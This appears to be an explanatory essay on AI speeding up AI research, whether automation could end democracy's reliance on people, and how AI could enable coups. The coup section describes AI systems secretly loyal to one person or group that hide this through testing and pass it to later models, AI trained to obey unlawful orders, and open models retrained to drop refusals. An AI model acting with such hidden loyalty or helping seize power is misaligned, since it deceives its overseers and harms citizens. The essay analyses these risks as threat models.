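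Anthropic was more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident in this view than before because its tests no longer captured further progress. METR thought that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

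Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages before the cuts. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, and it also suggests that Anthropic believes the speed-up is real. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress appeals to investors. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR acknowledges that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

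Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in METR's favour. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, who also forecasts AI progress, had expected AI to speed up the work by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the possible shortages changed several times during the assessment.

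### Can the loop sustain itself?

If AI doubled the speed of research and the speed-up then stayed at two, progress would be quick but steady. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each generation of models must speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists of whom two work at METR, turned this into a test. They multiply three quantities:

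1. The return to research, which is r.
2. How much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Eth and Davidson's model is the special case in which the second and third factors multiply to 1, so only r matters. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on Epoch's index and found that the product passes 1 if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

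The gap between 9% and 15% per point widens as the gains compound. Over 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent rate, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.6 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it eight times as productive. AI can therefore help researchers enormously and still fall well short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9% has been rising. The calculation also predates METR's assessment, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure now. But METR measured the pace of progress at one company, which can't be converted directly into a gain per point. Measuring the gain per point for several generations of models would help most. If each new model adds more to research productivity per point than the last, the loop is getting stronger, and a few such measurements would show roughly when it might pass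 the threshold.

Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips to train the next models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast at its new size.

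Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop through revenue can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop alone is too weak. This acceleration would be slower because chips and power take longer to add than a new training method, which can spread through a company in days. If the software loop falls just short of the threshold, progress would probably be fast for a few years and then continue only as fast as the chip supply allows.

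### Which abilities would improve?

AI could also get rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic output. AI needs only the narrow abilities to keep improving itself, so a model that was very good at making training cheaper would sustain the loop even if it couldn't tell whether a business owner was lying about his takings.

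This fits the evidence so far. AI has improved fastest where a program can check the answer, and training by trial and error is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, as Newsroom America notes. METR's twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure what it means for open-ended ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mostly leaves Anthropic out of its comparison with real work, because the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. So outsiders know least about everyday work at Anthropic, the company with the clearest sign of acceleration.

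The loop could even stall within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by just under half. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on the chips is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows until it can help with the rest.

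A spurt could still matter a lot. Five doublings of software efficiency would let a company run 32 times as many copies of the same model on its existing chips, or train a much better one. AI that improves at research in general, including choosing what to try, would presumably also learn to do more of the steps that had held it back.

### Would the economy take off too?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In a 2021 report on the same question, Tom Davidson put the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent world average. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

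The case for explosive growth is that people are the one input that money can't quickly multiply. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than double the output. If AI and robots could do every job, a firm could buy workers as it buys machines, and doubling both would double output. Suppose such an economy reinvests a quarter of its output, its equipment is worth three years of output, and 5% of the equipment wears out each year. It would grow by about 3% a year, an ordinary rate. If better technology made each unit of equipment four times as productive, the same rate of saving would give growth of about 28%. AI systems doing research would keep improving the technology, so growth would keep rising.

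The argument needs both full automation and better technology. Full automation alone would leave growth near 3% in this example, and better technology alone runs into an objection that Charles Jones, of Stanford, has since developed. He argues that production is like a chain, limited by its weakest links. Suppose that everything people buy requires a fixed mix of tasks, that AI makes some of them free and instant, and that the workers it replaces move to the rest. If the automated tasks took up half of all working time, output could at most double. Spread over ten years, that would be extra growth of about 7% a year, faster than rich countries have ever sustained for long, but the extra growth would end once output had doubled.

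History supports Jones's argument. The cost of computation has fallen by a factor of many millions since the 1950s, yet long-run growth in economic output per person in the United States has stayed near 2% a year. As computing became cheap, it stopped limiting most businesses, which still spent most of their money on things computers couldn't do.

But the limit rises steeply as people's share of the work shrinks. If AI and robots took over 95% of working time, output could grow 20-fold, or about 16% a year over 20 years. Assuming a fixed mix of tasks is also strict, because people would buy more of whatever became cheap and firms would redesign products to need less human work. Companies would have a strong incentive to aim AI research at the remaining bottlenecks, above all robotics.

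Much therefore depends on which kinds of work AI can match people at. If it matched them only at intellectual work, people would still do construction, care, transport and most manufacturing for a time, and Jones's argument would apply fully. Some intellectual work would also stay slow. Even if a tax office could audit every business in the country in an afternoon, the courts would still take years to hear the appeals. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if the loop sustained itself.

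In the first years after AI matches people, its abilities would most plausibly grow much faster than the economy. This matters because some of the political claims depend on what AI can do, while others depend on economic change. An AI system that can find weaknesses in another country's computer networks, or read every message citizens send, is powerful as soon as it works, whatever happens to GDP. But a government could stop needing its people's labour or taxes only after the economy had changed, which would take much longer.

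## Does democracy depend on the state needing its people?

Democracy probably depends in part on the state needing its people. Governments have relied on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and there is fairly good evidence that this helped people win the vote. There is much less evidence that people lose the vote once the need for them fades, mainly because no rich democracy has stopped needing most of its people. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, the rich and powerful would have far weaker reasons to share power. But elections, rival parties and the risk that a coup would fail could keep democracy going for a long time. AI that matched people only at intellectual work would reduce their leverage but not eliminate it, because states would still need builders, nurses and soldiers.

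### Four versions of the argument

The oldest of the four main versions is Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), which points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Garfinkel suspects that industrialization explains much of the change. In farming societies, the rich had a lot to fear from voters because they owned land, which is easy to seize and divide. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained when the state taught workers to read. Meanwhile, refusing democracy became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, could stop production, and served in mass armies.

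Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes would achieve nothing, machines could put down protests, and public schools would no longer make the rich richer. People without work might also demand much more redistribution, which would give the owners of the machines more to fear from voters. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live under democracy. He later cautioned against taking the number too seriously.

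Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme outcome, which he calls a tail risk. He argues that throughout history the owners of wealth have depended on other people's labour and skill. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and protected his peasants in return for their work. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then clean the house and grow the food. The family no longer sells cars, hires workers or buys groceries, so the state has almost no transactions to tax. The family also stops meeting other people, and may stop thinking of them as members of the same nation.

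Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called their 2025 version of the argument the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. This is the hypothesis that states living on oil or minerals need their people less, and so govern them worse and less democratically. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and that this reason disappears once AI brings in more. Its loss would affect even jobs that people would always prefer a person to do. Parents might still want a human teacher, but the state would have less reason to pay for the school. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil, because oil can run out and an oil state still needs people in its army and ministries.

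*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the explicit influence people have when they vote from the implicit influence they have because institutions can't work without them. Most people pay their taxes voluntarily, soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI took over these roles, people would lose their implicit influence even if elections continued. Politicians might also come to rely on AI for their own decisions.

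| | What AI would remove | Who would hold power | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | The elite's reasons to accept democracy | Rich and powerful people | More likely than not, over centuries |
| Carvalho | The dependence of social classes on each other | A small elite with its own AI and robots | A tail risk |
| Drago and Laine | The return on investing in people | States and companies that control AI, and owners of land and energy | The default, unless people prevent it |
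| Kulveit and colleagues | The reliance of the economy, culture and state on people | Possibly AI systems and no person at all | A substantial risk |

They also disagree about whether the state would be rich. Drago and Laine expect it to live on taxes from AI companies, much as Saudi Arabia lives on oil. Carvalho expects it to run short of money, especially outside the United States, because other countries would struggle to tax American AI companies. Voters lose in both cases, because a rich state could ignore them and a poor one might obey them but be unable to do much.

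The remedy depends on who would hold power. Carvalho wants competition law to limit how much of the economy a few people control. He also proposes sortition, or choosing some legislators by lot, as many countries choose juries. These legislators would know less than professional politicians, but he thinks expertise will matter less once AI can supply it, and whose interests legislators serve will matter more. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, splitting up the AI companies would not be enough, because a hundred competing owners might each hand their decisions to AI to keep up with the others.

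### Why would the powerful share power?

Much of this reasoning goes back to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then raise their taxes. Their answer is that elites feared revolution. They also explain why elites gave people votes when money might have seemed cheaper:

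1. People without the vote can sometimes threaten a revolt, especially in a crisis.
2. The elite could offer them money, but the threat usually passes, and everyone knows that the elite could then stop paying.
3. The vote makes the promise believable, because it lets people set taxes themselves in later years.
4. The elite can also use force, and will do so if force is cheap enough.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in *Democratization or Repression?* that protesters may read smaller concessions as weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and full democracy.

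In simplified form, an elite shares power when

S < R + L + p × W

Here S is what sharing power costs the elite each year, mainly in taxes that voters would impose. R is the cost of repression, and L is the output lost when people strike, work badly or leave the country. The last term is the risk of revolt, where *p* is the chance that one succeeds in a given year and W is the income the elite would lose. The published models are more complicated and follow both sides' choices over many years.

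All the numbers in the next table are invented. Before automation, output is 100 a year, and the elite and everyone else each receive half. After automation, machines do all the work, including physical work, and the elite owns the machines. Voters would then take half of the elite's income if they could. Machines also make repression cheaper and revolt less likely to succeed.

| | Before automation | After automation, same output | After automation, ten times the output |
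|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's income if it keeps all power (W) | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of sharing power (S) | 20 | 50 | 500 |
| Repression (R) | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost labour (L) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of revolt (p × W) | 10% × 50 = 5 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 1,000 = 20 |
| Total cost of refusing | 25 | 5 | 23 |
| Cheaper choice for the elite | Share power | Refuse | Refuse |

Before automation, the elite loses 20 by sharing power and 25 by refusing, so it gives people the vote. After automation, it loses 50 by sharing power and only 5 by refusing, so it refuses.

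The elite's choice can change long before automation is complete. In the first column, the elite would refuse as soon as lost labour fell from 12 to below 7. They would also refuse while people still did all the work if machines cut the cost of repression to 3 and the chance of a successful revolt to 2%, because refusing would then cost 16 and sharing 20. AI that reads messages and recognises faces could therefore change the elite's choice years before robots can do most physical jobs.

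There is some evidence that such systems work. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the technology helped suppress further unrest.

AI could also remove an old risk for repressive rulers, which is that an army strong enough to hold down the people can overthrow the ruler too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would not build up power of their own as generals do, at least if their owners can control them. If the owners can't, using AI for repression could be very dangerous for the ruler.

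The formula treats the decision as all or nothing, but an elite can share a little power or take a little back. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on Acemoglu and Robinson's correction of a formal result in their 2000 paper, treats democratisation as a matter of degree. By the same reasoning, people might keep their votes under automation but be able to decide less with them.

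### Being paid is different from having power

If automation also raised output tenfold, the elite could easily afford to support everyone. Restoring people's old income of 50 would take half of the elite's income in the table's second column but only 5% in the third. Doubling their old income would take only 10%. Even an elite that cared only slightly about other people might well pay that. Self-interest alone would be a weaker reason to pay, because a payment of 50 would cost more than the revolt risk of 20 it was meant to reduce.

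But the elite could still stop paying, and people whose work had been automated could no longer respond to a cut in their income by striking. Even if the payments were generous and continued for life, they could come with conditions. A government could, for example, stop paying anyone who joined a protest.

Kuwait is one of the closest real cases of a state that hardly needs its citizens' labour. The state employs most working citizens, and migrants do most of the work in private companies. Kuwaitis elect a parliament that has often challenged ministers, but the emir suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. It returned after the first two suspensions, the second time in 1992. The ruling family had promised to restore it while in exile during Iraq's invasion, when they needed their citizens' loyalty. This supports the argument that democracy depends on the state needing its people, but it also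 suggests that people whose labour hardly matters may still have something their rulers want, such as loyalty.

Great wealth could also make an elite more willing to share power. A 2% chance of revolt each year adds up to about 45% over 30 years. Someone with an income of 1,000 might give up half to avoid that risk, since the second 500 would hardly change how she lives. The comparison in the table leaves this out because it counts only money. But if machines cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the 30-year risk would be only 3%, and she would have little reason to give up anything. An elite's willingness to share power may therefore depend more on how reliable automated policing is than on how much it costs.

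### Does oil make states less democratic?

A government with oil revenue needs less from its taxpayers, which makes oil states the most obvious test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income, and this was true outside the Middle East as well. He tested three explanations and found some support for each:

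- Low taxes and generous public spending reduce the demand for representation.
- Oil money pays for security forces.
- Oil makes a country richer without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs in which they gain education and learn to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparisons between countries can mislead. The Gulf states had ruling families before they had oil, and might have kept them without it. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to follow individual countries over time and see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They generally found no such decline, and in some tests countries became more democratic.

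In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, separating the years before the 1970s from those after. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. If oil helps rulers to do without their people, the effect should appear only once the rulers receive the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil has made it harder for autocracies to become democratic since the 1970s, but not before. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, although Ross was defending his own earlier finding. His review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), had already concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

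In 2019 Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic escaped the effect. The second finding is more relevant to rich democracies. Research on oil therefore gives more reason to expect that AI would keep existing dictators in power than that it would end democracy in a country like Denmark.

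Rulers also vary a great deal in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries that came to earn slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend money on their people when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s. That threat was apparently strong enough to get Omanis hospitals and schools, but they still can't vote their ruler out.

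The comparison with oil probably understates what full automation could do, because oil revenue reduces only the state's need for taxes. Equatorial Guinea's president still needs soldiers, guards and clerks who will obey him. With enough capable machines, a ruler might need very few of them.

### Soldiers and strikers

Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) offers a theory of how war can bring democracy. A conscript who will gain nothing from victory has little reason to fight hard. The elite can promise him a better life after the war, but he may not believe it. Giving him the vote makes the promise credible. The theory predicts that democracy is most likely when the threat from abroad is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite has no need to offer anything. If it is very large, soldiers can trust the elite's promises even without the vote, because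 the elite will go on needing them.

Some history fits the idea that states extend the vote when they need people to fight. Britain introduced conscription in 1916. In 1918 it extended the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30, which raised the number of voters from about 8 million to 21 million. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". But Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and remained an autocracy. Britain's reform came soon after the Russian Revolution, so fear of revolt at home may have mattered as much as gratitude to soldiers.

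Governments have also stopped needing conscripts without taking anyone's vote away. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. This is some of the best direct evidence that democracy can outlast one of the needs that helped create it. The evidence is limited, though, because all three countries still needed volunteer soldiers, taxpayers and workers.

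The evidence on revolt is stronger. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested Acemoglu and Robinson's theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found strong support for it. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolt, which helps because unrest at home may result from arguments over reform. But many large demonstrations failed to produce any obvious reform, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

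Whether protest leads to democracy also depends partly on who protests. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig examined the social groups behind mass opposition movements since 1900. Countries were more likely to become democratic after movements led by industrial workers or the urban middle class, and the link was clearest for workers. These groups often want democracy and can organise to press for it. They can also stop work that the economy depends on, which unemployed protesters can't do, however many of them turn out.

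This supports the idea that losing economic power would weaken people politically, but it doesn't prove it, because factories gave workers unions, meeting places and common grievances as well as the power to strike. If organisation mattered more than strikes, people without jobs could keep some of their influence through churches, neighbourhood groups or parties. Needing workers also doesn't always lead a state to democracy. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats needed educated workers and democracy followed about two generations later. But China has also needed and educated a vast industrial workforce, and the Communist Party still rules.

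The same reasoning suggests that professionals, such as tax officials, would lose influence first if AI matched people at intellectual work by 2030 but robots lagged behind. They would lose most of their power to strike. Electricians, lorry drivers and nurses would keep theirs, and might even gain some, because machines could not yet do their work. Workers as a whole would lose less than professionals, although the middle class has often provided the leaders and money for democratic movements.

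### Could democracy outlast the need for people?

Norway is the usual counterexample. Oil and gas provide about 30% of the state's revenue, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, yet Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Botswana's government has long depended on diamonds, but the ruling party left office when it lost the 2024 election after 58 years in power.

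Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than 60 years before it found a large oil field. Most adults there also work and pay tax, so the state has never been able to do without them. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a huge income its people didn't earn, but not that democracy would survive if nobody's work mattered. Venezuela, a less encouraging case, relied on oil and changed governments through elections for four decades, until elected leaders dismantled its democracy after 1999.

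Pensioners are harder for the argument to explain. In rich countries most of them don't work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians compete for their votes. One reply is that attacking the voting rights of pensioners would anger workers, whom the state does need, because workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. That protection would disappear if nobody worked. A simpler explanation is that parties lose elections if they ignore pensioners, so politicians need people as voters whether or not anyone needs them as workers. This would remain true after automation as long as losing an election meant losing office.

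The record of existing democracies is fairly reassuring. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that from 1920 to 2019, periods of democratic decline ended in survival more often than in breakdown. It attributes survival to economic development and competition between parties. Treisman (2021) estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low, and far lower than in any democracy that has failed.

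Both findings rely heavily on the fact that rich democracies rarely collapse. If wealth itself protects democracy, perhaps because rich people have less reason to fight over money, then growth driven by AI should make democracy safer. But if wealth protects democracy because rich countries have needed educated and productive people, the protection could disappear while incomes kept rising. The Gulf monarchies became rich without becoming democratic, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. However, they were never democracies, so they can't settle whether a democracy would survive losing that protection.

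Ideas also matter. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most of its people were poor farmers, and has held elections ever since, apart from an interruption in the 1970s. A theory based on industry and the fear of losing land would not have predicted that. However, the V-Dem project has classed India as an electoral autocracy in recent years. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s even though slave owners still profited from it. The pressure for abolition came partly from slave revolts, but also from a mass campaign by people who had nothing to gain. Garfinkel accepts that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory leaves out culture.

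Whether shared values alone could sustain democracy is less clear. Treisman finds little evidence that fading popular support or weakening norms among politicians caused past democracies to fail. That makes rule-breaking by today's politicians less worrying, but it also suggests that norms may not have been what kept democracies alive. Carvalho adds that an elite served entirely by machines would have little contact with other people and might lose its sympathy for them. This is speculation, and the change would probably take decades, because the machines' first owners would have grown up in ordinary societies.

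Abolishing democracy is also riskier than never introducing it. In the middle column of the invented example, the elite keeps 50 a year under democracy and would keep 95 without it. If a failed attempt to abolish elections would lose the elite everything, and it cared only about its average income, it would try whenever the chance of failure was below about 47%. With ten times the output, it would keep 500 under democracy and 977 without it, and would try whenever the chance of failure was below about 49%. Few people who already have 500 would risk it all at those odds, so growth could protect democracy by making its most powerful opponents too well off to take the risk.

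Elections also help people to resist together. It is hard to know when enough others will join a protest, but if a ruler cancels a scheduled election, everyone learns at once that he has broken the rules. Some judges, officers and rival politicians may then refuse to cooperate. AI could weaken this protection by replacing the people who might refuse, although whether a small group could seize power that way depends on who controls the AI systems.

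None of this helps much against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to abolish anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People might well interrupt it. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes how American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023, and how dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment the following year. But both groups won by refusing to work, a power that automation would take away, so people could resist most effectively before they became easy to replace.

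Governments still depend heavily on workers for revenue. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment provided just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Taxes on company profits provided only about 11.5% in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching these shares, because a state that drew most of its money from a few AI companies would begin to resemble an oil state.

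This creates a problem for the most obvious way to help people who lose their jobs, which is to tax AI companies and share out the money. Dorrell notes that a government living on such taxes might listen more to those companies than to the public. A tax ministry that now needs thousands of inspectors and the cooperation of millions of taxpayers might need only a small team to negotiate with five firms. Norway avoided this problem partly because its voters controlled the state before the oil money arrived. Today's democracies have the same advantage, and they would have more time to use it if robots and economic change came decades after parity rather than within a few years.

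## Could a small group, or one country, use AI to take power?

A small group could take power more easily with AI, because AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse to take part. The greatest danger comes from heads of government, who already command the forces and agencies that would use the AI. A company would find it harder, since it has no army and the police can reach its data centres. In 2026, people still do nearly all the jobs in which workers could stop a coup by refusing to take part. The danger therefore depends less on when AI matches human ability than on how soon governments give those jobs to AI, and on whose orders the AI follows. A country with a lead of several months in AI has so far gained limited power over others, but the same lead would matter far more if AI research became much faster.

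### Why it matters that people can refuse

A coup can succeed or fail in a night, much faster than economic leverage fades. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and citizens and parliamentary staff got in their way. 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said that public resistance and the soldiers' passive conduct had made the vote possible.

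*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing other people's cooperation. Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained why in a 2026 interview, Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. A leader needs hundreds or thousands of soldiers and officials. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and officials can delay a doubtful order or question whether it is lawful. But a developer could train the AI that replaces them to obey completely.

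A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to take power when a plot needs many people. Suppose it needs 100, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins the plot, for example by warning the press. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot gets past all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 0.004%. If AI did the work of all but ten people, the chance would be about 90%.

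Soldiers watch each other when deciding whether to obey an order, so both refusal and obedience can spread. Copies of a single AI model would be even less independent, because they would all tend to make the same decision. A million copies of a model that refuses unlawful orders would be a stronger barrier to a takeover than any human army has been, but if someone has trained the model to obey such orders anyway, none of the copies will object.

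### When have coups succeeded?

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or about half, succeeded. Plotters mostly try where they expect to win, and coups have been far more common in poor countries, so a coup in Denmark would not necessarily have even odds.

Coup plotters often win with few troops. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they do what they expect other officers to do. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, traditionally by taking over the radio station. Davidson described the same process in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), saying that the plotters' claim to be in charge becomes believable if nobody visibly opposes them. Singh found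 that coup attempts led by generals succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while those from the lowest ranks succeeded less than a third of the time.

Several failed coups fit his account. When French generals seized Algiers in 1961, President de Gaulle broadcast an appeal that conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. In Turkey in 2016, plotters held the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets.

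Refusal by civilians has a more mixed record. In Berlin in 1920, a general strike and uncooperative civil servants helped end the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup by right-wing officers and politicians, in less than a week. After Myanmar's army took power in 2021, large numbers of doctors, teachers and officials stopped work, but the generals kept control of the capital because most soldiers still obeyed them.

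Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that between 1900 and 2006, 53% of major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They attribute part of the difference to soldiers and police who changed sides or held back. Protesters could not win over obedient machines, so the historical success rate would be a poor guide to the protesters' chances.

### Three ways AI could help a plot

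Davidson and his co-authors set out three risk factors. A forum post from May 2026, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, also summarises them.

The simplest route is AI that is openly loyal to particular leaders. A president might order military AI that obeys the commander-in-chief, and this could look like ordinary military discipline. But human soldiers swear loyalty to a constitution or a country as well as obeying their commander, and the AI would need an equivalent. Because the loyalty is open, a legislature can ask whom the systems obey before it pays for them. This route also requires machines that can use force, and today's armies still rely on people to operate, arm and repair their weapons.

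An AI system that seemed to respect the law while secretly serving one person or organisation would be harder to detect. If it helped to develop later models, it could pass its hidden loyalty on to them, and armed forces might eventually adopt one. The plotter would have to keep the secret for years, through successive models and rounds of testing, and a single discovery could expose the whole plan. Hidden loyalties are more dangerous if few people work on AI development, because there are fewer potential whistleblowers.

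The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50%. He thinks outsiders might not notice one that came from better software alone, because it would need no new data centres. A company might also keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them. A few hundred or a few thousand people could then control the technology while the rest of society knew little about how powerful it was.

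Claude Mythos was an early example of exclusive access to an AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* considers this sensible but notes that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves. It also argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country during a political crisis.

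A commenter who accepts much of this doubts that software weaknesses are the main constraint. He points out that skilled young people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the break-in is rarely the decisive step. Singh's theory supports his view, because it implies that disruption helps a plot only if officers and officials conclude that the plotters have won, and a blackout alone gives them no reason to think so.

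Rival developers limit exclusive access to the most capable AI. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on Epoch's capabilities index. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, spread the technology further, but anyone can also retrain them to drop their refusals. The commenter argues that the longer one company keeps such a model to itself, the more others will want to pressure or infiltrate the company, so wider release would be safer. Wider release is probably safer for defenders who can act quickly, but a hospital or a town council might take years to repair its systems. Neither rival developers nor open-weight models help much against openly loyal AI. If a president commands the army's drones, having equally capable chatbots would do little to help his opponents.

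### Who could do it?

*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, distinguishes between a military coup, a private group building its own armed force, and an elected leader dismantling the limits on his power.

| Actor | What it already has | What AI could add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Legal authority over the army, police and agencies | Forces and officials that don't refuse | Courts, legislature and existing staff |
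| Military faction | Weapons and some troops | Control of automated forces without other officers' consent | Units that stay loyal to the government |
| Company | The best AI and the people who understand it | Expert labour for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks | No legal authority and no army |

A head of government could take power through steps that each look reasonable. Davidson points to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led in the United States in 2025, as an early sign of how efficiency can justify replacing officials. If AI does the work of a tax office more cheaply, few voters will object. But a president who wanted to audit his opponents would no longer need an official to agree. Courts could rule the audits illegal, and someone would probably enforce the ruling if people still staffed the police and ministries, but the courts would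 have nobody to enforce it if AI that answered only to the president ran them.

Automation could help even a small military faction take power. At present, such a faction must persuade, deceive or defeat other units. If many automated units shared one control system, whoever controlled that system might need no other support. Armies can reduce this risk by dividing control among several commands and buying from several suppliers, though this is somewhat slower and more expensive.

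A company would have to turn expertise into physical force. Building weapons takes factories, materials and months or years, so the government would have time to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company less likely than a government project or an international consortium to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government starts with far more military power. An executive who wanted political power would more plausibly ally with a head of government, or supply the state with AI secretly loyal to the executive.

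Companies can also obstruct a government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said its contract contained similar limits. So one company's refusal may only delay a government that can turn to another supplier.

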